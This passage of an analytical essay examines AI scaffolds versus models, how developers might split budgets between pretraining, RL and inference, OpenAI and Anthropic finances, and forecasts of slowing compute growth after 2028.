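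Zhang and colleagues wrote that their claim would be refuted by an experiment that varied both models and scaffolds and found that models mattered more. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes close to refuting it. Across 642 tasks, differences between models explained 2.7 per cent of the variation in success and differences between scaffolds explained 0.3 per cent, while differences between tasks explained 32 per cent. However, the model Inkling lost 6 to 8 points in one scaffold, and Zhang and colleagues report their own controlled comparison that supports their claim.

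Much of the disagreement may come from including scaffolds that barely work. Liu and Han describe a study in which one scaffold's score rose from 19.1 to 73.4 per cent after researchers connected it to the test properly. Such large gains are possible because a faulty connection can waste most of a model's ability. Differences between scaffolds that already work well are usually much smaller.

### Whether better models need less design

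*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, suggests that the gains from better scaffolds have shrunk. The 2024 model GPT-4o solved 23.2 per cent of programming tasks in one scaffold and 38.8 per cent in another. For more recent Claude and Gemini models, the developers' own scaffolds beat the best open ones by only 2 to 4 points. These comparisons differ, however, because the first covers a wide range of scaffolds and the second covers only good ones.

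*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested four models while varying parts of one scaffold. The results fit the idea that better models need less help. Ready-made tools helped the models that were poor at using a command line, but the models that were good at it solved more tasks, at lower cost, with the command line alone.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a model has access only to the information its scaffold provides and stores, so no amount of training can replace feedback that the scaffold leaves out. They are right that even the best model needs some scaffold to act on a computer, but this does not show that a more elaborate one would help.

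Developers can also train the benefit of a scaffold into the model. Users once had to prompt models to reason step by step, but RL training now teaches models to do this without being asked. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) put small models in scaffolds that searched for solutions to puzzles, then trained new models on records of those searches. New models of the same size did not match the scaffolded originals, regardless of the amount of training data. Larger models did, and so did same-size models when the scaffold was simpler or, on arithmetic problems, when the model could write a longer chain of thought.

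The pattern was similar in competition mathematics. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 43.6 per cent in a scaffold that called it 85 times per problem. The same model, trained to reproduce the process in one continuous answer, reached only about 36 per cent, but a model with 4 billion parameters matched the scaffolded score. The developer replaced the scaffold with more training and a model that costs about 2.4 times as much per token.

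Gai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit. Suppose a model can determine only whether two places on a map are directly connected. A scaffold can query it repeatedly, keep a list of the places reached and work out whether a route exists. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a model with a fixed number of layers cannot do the same for every map in a single pass, or even after a short chain of thought.

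Training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with RL in a single scaffold scored 59.8 there and 48.1 in unfamiliar variants. Training it in many variants raised its score in unfamiliar ones to 58.6 and barely changed its score in the original scaffold. Part of the gain from a company's own scaffold may therefore come from training the model to work with it.

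### From ability to use

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Programmers could already use similar models through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT let anyone use one for free by typing a message on a web page. Two months later, it had about 100 million monthly users, according to a widely reported estimate.

Besides adding the chat page, OpenAI had trained the model for conversation with methods like those behind InstructGPT, which brought by far the largest gain in the table above. The service was also free and widely publicized. Nobody can separate the effects of these causes, because OpenAI did not offer the same model free without the chat page. Still, the example shows that use can grow enormously within weeks without a new pretraining run.

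Test scores also don't capture some differences that matter to users. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models on 50 command-line tasks. OpenCode and another scaffold, OpenHands, had identical pass rates with each model. But when OpenHands failed, it often delivered a plausible but wrong solution, which a user would have to catch. OpenCode never did this, but it ran out of time more often and averaged about two idle steps per task, during which the user had to wait.

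Controlled evidence on usability is scarce. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI code editor Cursor and Claude 3.7 Sonnet than without AI. Most had less than 50 hours of practice with such tools, and they misjudged how much the AI helped them. But the experiment compared AI with no AI, and the models it used are now old. To measure the returns to design, researchers would have to give several groups of users the same model and vary the interface or the amount of user training.

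At the end of 2025, one observer judged that models had become much more impressive over the year but not proportionally more useful, except in programming. Programmers objected that this greatly understated the change. A year earlier they had written code themselves, and now they mostly wrote instructions and checked the results. One of them argued that usefulness has a threshold, because people adopt a tool only once it saves more effort than it takes to use. If so, models can improve steadily for a long time with little effect on how much people use them, and then use can jump suddenly.

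In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those improvements. If so, a company that reorganises its work around an existing model may gain more than one that only switches to a better model. Customers, rather than the developer, would bear much of the cost of that reorganisation.

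### Testing the logarithmic claim

To show that design has logarithmic returns, researchers would have to keep the model fixed, increase a measured input such as engineering hours tenfold several times, and find that each increase produced the same gain. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, which tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming scaffold, with the same model on the same 50 tasks. The releases solved between 23 and 39 per cent of the tasks, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest scored highest.

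This apparent saturation is also consistent with a logarithmic return. Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, so a lot of work had gone into it before the first release tested. If the 35 releases less than doubled the total effort, a logarithmic law would also predict a small gain, and 50 tasks are too few to detect one reliably.

The amount of code is another possible measure of input. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), AI agents rewrote their own scaffolds over five rounds. One scaffold grew from 49 to 1,210 lines, about 25-fold. Scores rose for three models in the experiment and fell for one. But good design can also mean removing code. Zhang and colleagues mention that when the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent.

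Some apparent returns to design are returns to inference compute. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared automatic redesign of a scaffold with making more attempts, at the same budget. On a set of command-line tasks, three models averaged 68.2 per cent with the original scaffold and 67.4 per cent after redesign. They averaged 72.3 per cent when each model made five attempts and chose the best itself. But in long, unfamiliar video games that gave the model detailed feedback, redesign beat repeated refinement in a fixed scaffold by 80 per cent on one test and 11 per cent on another.

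Logarithmic returns to design are a conjecture. Cotton-Barratt's law would predict them if the possible improvements to a product varied widely in difficulty, but a few large improvements followed by saturation would fit the evidence just as well. Connecting a model to a command line for the first time, or giving it a chat interface, is a large improvement that a developer can make only once. After that, comparisons between working scaffolds mostly show small differences.

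### What design costs

Two techniques in the earlier table have similar compute-equivalent gains but very different costs. The developer in the running example spends $1 billion on training and 30 cents a query. Training its model to use tools, as Toolformer does, would cost about $1 million in compute and add nothing to running costs. Choosing the best of 100 answers would cost about $500,000 upfront but raise the cost of a query to $60. Training a better model with 26 times the compute would cost another $25 billion and raise the cost of a query to about $1.53, because the model would be larger. Beyond roughly 430 million queries, the better model would be cheaper than choosing the best of 100 answers.

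The cost of building an interface or scaffold is mostly upfront, and rivals can copy the result cheaply. Anyone can see how a chat page works, and the code of OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent is public. A developer's own scaffold may also offer little advantage. Liu and Han found that, with a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek's scaffold did no better than the three general ones.

Maintenance adds salary costs every year. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five widely used scaffolds averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and that bug fixes made up about 30 per cent of the changes to the code.

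New features can also raise the cost of every use. The first nine releases of Qwen Code in the test used about 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest ones used about 668,000. The instructions had grown by 8 per cent and the model took 18 per cent more turns. These increases compound because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If costs rose in proportion to tokens, the same change would raise the developer's cost in the example from 30 to 51 cents a query, adding $21 billion over 100 billion queries.

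Actual costs usually rise less than that because providers charge less for text the model has already processed. Vats and Golev found that one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. When Liu and Han applied list prices, the most expensive scaffold cost 8 per cent more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

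A simpler scaffold can use more tokens than a complex one. At each step, mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used more tokens overall because it took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the record of earlier steps grew with each one.

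## How the costs add up for a developer

A developer pays for all these inputs from one budget, so money spent on a larger training run cannot also pay for longer answers or more researchers. If every input has logarithmic returns, a short calculation gives the best split. The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic show roughly how two large developers divide their money in practice.

### Dividing a fixed budget

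Suppose a developer spends x₁ on pretraining, x₂ on RL training and x₃ on inference, and that

capability = a₁ ln x₁ + a₂ ln x₂ + a₃ ln x₃

Each coefficient a sets how much capability rises when the developer doubles that input. One more dollar on an input adds a/x. If a dollar added more in pretraining than in inference, the developer could improve the model by moving a dollar from inference to pretraining. At the best split, a/x is therefore the same for every input, and with a total budget B,

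x₁ = B × a₁ / (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)

and likewise for the other two. Each input gets a share of the budget proportional to its gain per doubling, and the shares stay the same however large the budget becomes. Even an input with poor returns gets something, because the first few doublings of a very small sum cost almost nothing.

Toby Ord applied this rule in the exchange with readers that Tremlett and Ord published, suggesting a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2 between pretraining, RL and inference. He meant it as an example and expects the pretraining figure to fall as developers run out of high-quality text. The ratio matches the exchange rates in his essays, where a hundredfold increase in pretraining, a millionfold increase in RL and a thousandfold increase in inference each produce the same improvement. It is only as reliable as those estimates, and the one for RL is weak.

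The table applies the ratio to a budget of $6 billion. Capability is in units such that doubling the whole budget adds 6.

| Pretraining, RL, inference ($ billion) | Capability compared with the best split | Budget that would do as well if divided 3:1:2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | $6.0 billion |
| 2, 2, 2 | −0.8 | $5.5 billion |
| 1, 1, 4 | −2.8 | $4.4 billion |
| 3.6, 0.006, 2.4 | −6.1 | $3.0 billion |

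An equal split wastes only about 8 per cent of the money, so a developer does not need to know the coefficients precisely. Neglecting an input wastes far more. In the last row, RL gets a thousandth of the budget, and raising that share to a sixth would improve the model as much as doubling all spending.

### Adding the number of uses

The quality of an answer depends on what the developer spends on that answer, v, while the inference bill is v multiplied by the number of uses, N. Suppose the developer wants to reach a fixed level of capability as cheaply as possible. If T is the cost of all training, then

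capability = a ln T + b ln v

total cost = T + N × v

Ord's ratio gives a = 4 (pretraining and RL together) and b = 2. Raising T by 1 per cent then improves the model as much as raising v by 2 per cent. At the cheapest combination these two changes cost the same, so 1 per cent of T equals 2 per cent of N × v. In general,

N × v = (b/a) × T

Total inference spending therefore stays at half of training spending, however many queries the model answers. Substituting this into the capability formula shows that T and the total cost both grow as N^(b/(a+b)), while v shrinks as N^(−a/(a+b)). With a = 4 and b = 2, ten times as many queries raises the total cost about 2.15 times and cuts the best spending per query to about a fifth. The table starts from an invented case in which the cheapest way to serve a billion queries is to spend $1 billion on training and 50 cents on each query.

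| Queries | Training | Spending per query | Total inference | Total cost | Average cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.0 billion | 50 cents | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.50 |
| 10 billion | $2.2 billion | 11 cents | $1.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 32 cents |
| 100 billion | $4.6 billion | 2.3 cents | $2.3 billion | $7.0 billion | 7 cents |
| 1 trillion | $10 billion | 0.5 cents | $5 billion | $15 billion | 1.5 cents |

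Every plan in the table gives the same capability. A developer that kept the first plan when serving 100 billion queries would pay $51 billion instead of $7 billion. The average cost falls faster than in the basic formula F/N + v, where v is constant, because a developer with more customers also has reason to spend less on each answer.

The developer in the running example spends $1 billion on training and $30 billion on answering 100 billion queries, which is far from this balance. With the same coefficients, it could reach the same capability for $5.9 billion in total by spending $3.9 billion on training and 2 cents on each query.

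N is the number of times a model is used before a better one replaces it, which happens quickly. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, a newsletter article on the company's share prospectus, reports that model versions released in the previous six months brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer replaces its models twice as often, each model gets half the uses. Reaching the same capability then costs 21 per cent less per model but 59 per cent more per year.

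### Where the calculation fails

The formula treats running costs as independent of training, but under the Chinchilla rule, raising T by 1 per cent makes the model larger and adds half a per cent to the inference bill. Including this effect raises the best level of inference spending from half of T to two-thirds, and a tenfold increase in uses then multiplies the total cost by 2.5 instead of 2.15.

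The formula also assumes that more of one input can always make up for less of another. But RL training draws on abilities that pretraining created, and a model without RL training can make little use of a long chain of thought. When inputs depend on each other, the best way to divide a budget changes with its size, as the best share for RL did in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments. Researchers and computing power may also depend on each other, and nobody has measured a coefficient for researchers or design, so a company cannot use the rule to decide how many people to hire.

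The first plan in the table runs into limits when the number of queries is very small or very large. For a million queries, it would call for $100 million of training and $50 per query, a hundred times the original spending per query. On many tests, scores level off long before spending gets that high, and only better training would raise them further. For a trillion queries, the plan would allow half a cent each, which may be too little for the model to finish its reasoning.

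Even the logarithmic formula holds only approximately and over a limited range. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that the company sees results rise with the logarithm of RL training time on a wide variety of tasks, not just mathematics contests. That supports the formula over the range Anthropic has tried, but the curves flattened in controlled experiments by Khatri and colleagues.

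### Other estimates of the split

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues warn that developers may miss cheaper combinations if they choose model size, training text and inference tokens separately or in fixed proportions. They represent reasoning as a search through a network of skills, and find that the best way to use inference compute depends on the task's difficulty and the AI model's ability. If they are right, a and b differ from task to task, and a company with many kinds of customers can only use average values.

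Villalobos and Atkinson's estimated exchange rates limit that average. For most language tasks, they expected a 10- to 100-fold increase in inference compute to replace about a 10-fold increase in training compute. That makes a between one and two times b, so inference should take between a third and a half of the total. Their figures for reasoning tasks and for tasks whose answers are easy to check fall in the same range. Ord's ratio of one-third is at the bottom of that range.

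Some older measurements of inference's share are higher. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite reports from Google, where inference used 60 per cent of machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and from Meta, which gave a 65 per cent share for a language model in 2022. Google's figure covers all its machine learning, not just language models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also say that inference often uses far more compute than training for leading language models, but the recent accounts of two leading developers suggest the opposite.

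### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified independently.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5 times |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 times |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 times |
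| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 times |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 times |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4 times |

Cost of revenue is mostly the cost of running models for users. It fell from 72 to 57 cents for each dollar of revenue, so serving customers became more profitable. Even so, the operating loss more than doubled, because research and development alone cost more than the company earned.

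OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, give a rough split of its compute spending. Of the $17.2 billion it paid in 2025, $10.6 billion counted as research and development and $6.0 billion as cost of revenue. Zitron believes the $10.6 billion mostly paid for training models. OpenAI's other $8.6 billion of research and development spending had to cover researchers' pay, but also data and computing power from other suppliers, so it is only an upper limit on the cost of research staff.

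Anthropic's figures come from its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware used the filing to estimate how Anthropic used its compute.

| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
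| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access (estimate, at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. That cost was equal to 88 per cent of revenue in early 2025 and 15 per cent a year later. Training, research and internal use grew fivefold, and their share of all compute rose from about half to about two-thirds.

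Ord's 3:1:2 ratio implies almost exactly two-thirds for training and one-third for inference, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are close to that split. Some of this agreement is luck. The ratio implies a constant split, but Anthropic's changed a great deal within a year. The research category also includes much more than training runs for released models, which by one estimate took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Inference spending depends on customer demand and the capacity left to meet it, as well as on the best length for an answer.

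Staff cost much less than compute. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts Anthropic's personnel costs at $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of that period. Compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion over the same months, out of $34.5 billion in operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Personnel therefore made up 14 per cent of expenses and compute 55 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the third-quarter personnel cost was company stock, which dilutes shareholders but uses no cash.

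Anthropic's personnel costs, which cover everyone from researchers to lawyers, came to about $3.1 billion in the first half of the year. Even if every employee had worked on research, pay would have been at most 34 per cent of the combined cost of staff and research compute. The older estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model is therefore probably too high for Anthropic today.

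### What the categories hide

**Research compute.** Anthropic runs all its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides them. Training runs, failed experiments and the Claude agents its engineers use count as research and development. The agents are a per-use cost, and their share may be growing quickly now that Claude writes most of the company's code.

Accountants treat model development as research, so its cost does not reduce gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic's gross margin was 85 per cent in the first half of 2026. Most software companies account for development the same way, but they can sell a finished program for years. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so it must regularly pay to train new ones. OnlyCFO calculated, as an illustration, that counting half of research and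 development as a direct cost would lower the margin to 55.5 per cent, and counting all of it would lower it to about 26 per cent.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, these sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic records the fees as sales and marketing, although they rise with every sale. Tom's Hardware finds that subtracting partner fees and marketing as well as serving costs leaves 66 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 85. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Anthropic counts all the revenue from partner sales as its own and pays for the compute behind them, while OpenAI treats such sales differently. Comparisons of the two companies' margins are therefore unreliable.

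**Free users.** ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in 2026, about 50 million of whom paid, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Each free answer uses computing power but brings in no subscription fee. The reported accounts do not show how much of its compute OpenAI uses to serve free users, so nobody outside the company can calculate what a paying customer costs.

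The widely reported net losses are a poor measure of the cost of AI. Anthropic's net loss was $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can exchange for shares rose in value with the company. Its operating loss was $1.3 billion. OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025 also includes a large charge of this kind.

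### Paying for compute before the revenue arrives

A developer has to reserve chips long before customers use them, although the formula T + N × v treats inference as a cost paid only when a customer asks a question. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and owes many of its suppliers a minimum sum whether or not it uses the chips. Much of its inference cost is therefore fixed for each period instead of varying with use. Anthropic can move idle chips to research, so its risk of paying for unused capacity is smaller than that of a company that only serves customers.

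Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts these commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within a year of September 2026, and the payments grow later. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then rose by 47 per cent in the third to $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recover the spending.

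In early 2026, Amodei described the danger of buying too much computing capacity. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was on course for about $10 billion. He reasoned that building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, by which time revenue could pass $1 trillion if the trend continued (Fortune, 2026). If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would be $250 billion after two years. A company that had bought capacity for the faster trend would then have a quarter of the revenue it had planned on, and Amodei said an error of this size would mean bankruptcy.

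Buying too little compute is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. This spending was about half of its compute bill for the quarter and a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

So far Anthropic has hardly needed investors' money to cover losses. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion. That reserve would cover almost twice the payments due over the next year, but only about 15 per cent of its total commitments.

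### Whether exponential spending can pay

If each step in capability costs ten times as much as the last, continued spending is worthwhile only if the value of each step grows about as fast. Altman argues in *Three Observations* that the value grows faster. He describes the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence as "super-exponential in nature" and therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

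In exponential growth, value rises by the same factor at every step, while in super-exponential growth the factor also rises. The table compares the two using invented values. In the middle column, value quadruples at each step. In the last column, it doubles at the first step, then grows 8-fold, 32-fold and 128-fold over the next three.

| Step in capability | Cost | Value, exponential | Value, super-exponential |
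|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 16 |
| 2 | 100 | 128 | 128 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2,048 | 524,288 |

Up to step 2, both kinds of growth cover the cost, and an investor could not tell from the last result which one applied. At step 3, one loses half the money spent, while the other returns four times the amount spent. Past profits are therefore weak evidence that the next tenfold increase will be profitable.

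Altman gives no measurements for his claim. The claim also depends on how intelligence is measured, and there is no agreed unit. Testing whether ten times the spending creates at least ten times the value would avoid this problem.

METR's time horizon can be used to roughly compare cost with value. By the earlier estimate, ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about four. If an hour of human work always has the same value, a task four times as long is worth four times as much, which is less than the tenfold increase in cost. Ben West, a participant in the exchange with Ord, described this way of valuing tasks but thought it was an implausible simplification. A model that can finish a whole project may be worth much more than one that can do a quarter of it, and a better model can also attract more customers.

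Value to society also differs from revenue. In the same post, Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread widely through the economy instead of staying with the companies that made it. If AI follows that pattern, investors could lose money on investments that are worthwhile for the world.

Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, presents figures in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that show the company's compute and revenue growing together. Compute is measured in gigawatts of data-centre electrical power, and revenue as a yearly rate.

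| Year | Compute | Revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar explains the pattern as a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract users, and revenue from those users pays for more compute. She also believes more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

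Ord accepts the numbers but doubts this explanation. If revenue triples whenever compute triples, it follows a power law with an exponent of 1, whereas loss falls as compute to the power of only about 0.05. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the usefulness of better models, competition, the supply of new customers and the shift from training to inference combined to give an exponent of exactly 1. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, or that the company sets its prices so that revenue keeps up with investment. He does not believe ten times the compute in one of those years would have produced ten times the revenue.

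A shortage of chips would explain part of the pattern more simply. If customers are waiting, twice the capacity can serve twice as many people, and revenue doubles without any improvement in the model. Friar describes revenue as a measure of OpenAI's ability to serve customers. But a shortage explains only the compute used for serving, and in 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft more for research than for serving.

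In Anthropic's accounts, revenue has no fixed relation to compute spending. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, revenue grew 14-fold while compute spending grew 3.8-fold, an exponent of about 2. Revenue per dollar of compute reached $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter, when compute spending grew faster than revenue and the exponent was about 0.7. Expensive short-term contracts account for some of the fall.

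Those contracts also support Ord's view of cause and effect, since Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds the capacity it has reserved. Its long contracts are harder to interpret, because Anthropic signed them before it had the revenue to pay for them but did so expecting revenue to grow. A better test would be a delay unrelated to demand, such as a data centre that opens six months late because of a power supply problem. If Friar is right, the developer's revenue should then fall behind that of rivals whose chips arrived on time.

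## What logarithmic returns imply for AI forecasts

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, steady progress requires effective compute to keep multiplying. Its growth has three sources:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Spending cannot grow at its present rate for long. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the full cost of the largest training systems at $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026, which is 2.35-fold growth a year. At that pace a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. By 2036, one system would cost about as much as the world economy now produces in a year.

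Power and chips have similar limits. The power supply of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Five more years of tripling would take it to about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity use of the United States. One commenter on the essay estimated that AI used only 5 to 10 per cent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. AI companies can therefore grow for some years by taking over existing capacity. After that, chip supply can grow only as fast as TSMC and its competitors build factories.

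### Years per tenfold gain

When spending stops growing, developers still get better chips for the same money and better algorithms from their researchers. The table shows how long a tenfold gain in effective compute would then take. It uses the essay's growth rates for spending (2.35-fold a year) and compute per dollar (1.4-fold), and the earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency in pretraining grew threefold a year. The last column assumes that a tenfold gain in effective compute doubles METR's time horizon about twice, a roughly fourfold increase.

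| Case | Growth in effective compute per year | Years per tenfold gain | Time for the time horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 9.9-fold | 1.0 | 6 months |
| Spending flat, algorithms improve as before | 4.2-fold | 1.6 | 10 months |
| Spending flat, algorithms slow down in proportion to compute | 1.9-fold | 3.6 | 21 months |
| Spending flat, algorithms stop improving | 1.4-fold | 6.8 | 41 months |

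In the third case, a slower supply of chips also slows the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The gap between the second and third rows is larger than the gap between the first and second, so the forecast depends more on what happens to research after spending growth ends than on the end of that growth.

Algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about sevenfold a year, instead of threefold, to fully offset flat spending. Some published estimates are that high, and AI systems that do research might push the rate higher still.

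The slowdown would probably also be delayed. Another commenter expected that if growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the compute they already have. The same commenter guessed that if companies stopped adding both chips and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

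### The case for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts how these limits will affect pretraining. Between 2022 and 2028, the computing power of the largest training systems might grow 2,000-fold. If funding then stops growing, computing power would increase 1.4-fold a year and take another 22 years, until about 2050, to grow 2,000-fold again. A commenter who expected chip production to keep expanding estimated 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten this period to about 17 years.

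Training text would run short at about the same time. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model is active for each token. This saves compute but requires more text. The essay estimates that the largest run possible in 2028 would ideally use about 1,400 trillion tokens if 1/32 of the model were active for each token. Developers might have about 100 trillion good tokens, so they would have to repeat them 14 times, which is close to the point where repetition stops helping much.

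The essay also questioned whether RL training could take over from pretraining. In one experiment it describes, RL-trained models beat their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. RL might therefore only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. That worry looks weaker now that AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, many of which specialists had failed to solve for decades.

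The forecast applies only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Given Anthropic's revenue and spending commitments in 2026, a $140 billion training system seems much more affordable than it did in early 2025. But when costs grow 2.35-fold a year, doubling the largest sum investors will pay postpones the slowdown by only about ten months, and a tenfold increase by less than three years.

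### Time horizons if compute growth slows

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues worked out how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. Both had grown at steady exponential rates since 2019. They assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency improves according to the Jones model of research, with compute for experiments as the only input. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

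They tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method but differ in size. Ten times the training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8, slightly less than the estimate from the Epoch index. The relation was roughly linear on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top.

The model bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by the news site The Information. These follow the past trend until about 2028 and then slow down. The model predicts that AI will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

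Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, each remaining doubling adds seven months to the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that returns to compute shrink as models grow, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

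The most important assumption is that chips, not researchers, limit progress. It excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research speed up their own improvement without more chips, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast would no longer apply if this happened.

### Ord's forecast

In a February 2026 exchange published with Tremlett, Toby Ord predicted that the "tail-wind" from adding compute, which had driven much of AI progress since 2020, would roughly halve even while developers could still pay for more scaling. His prediction was about the practical benefit of adding chips, and he was neutral on whether the pretraining laws would continue to hold.

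When Ben West asked whether the benefit would halve again with each generation, Ord replied that the pattern was hard to describe in detail. He meant that scaling would be perhaps half as important as before, not that progress at any given date would be half as fast. He expected progress to slow only a little in 2026, because developers could still increase RL compute perhaps a hundredfold, and to slow appreciably in 2027 or later.

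In the worked example, physical compute supplies about half of the growth in effective compute, measured in tenfold steps. If that contribution halved and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold gain in effective compute would take 1.4 years instead of 1.0. If yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency also rose from threefold to 5.4-fold, the two changes would cancel out. Ord could then be right about scaling even if a chart of capability over time showed no slowdown.

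### What the data from 2026 can test

AI progress has not slowed so far. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines described this best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

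The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not emphasised in RL training. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

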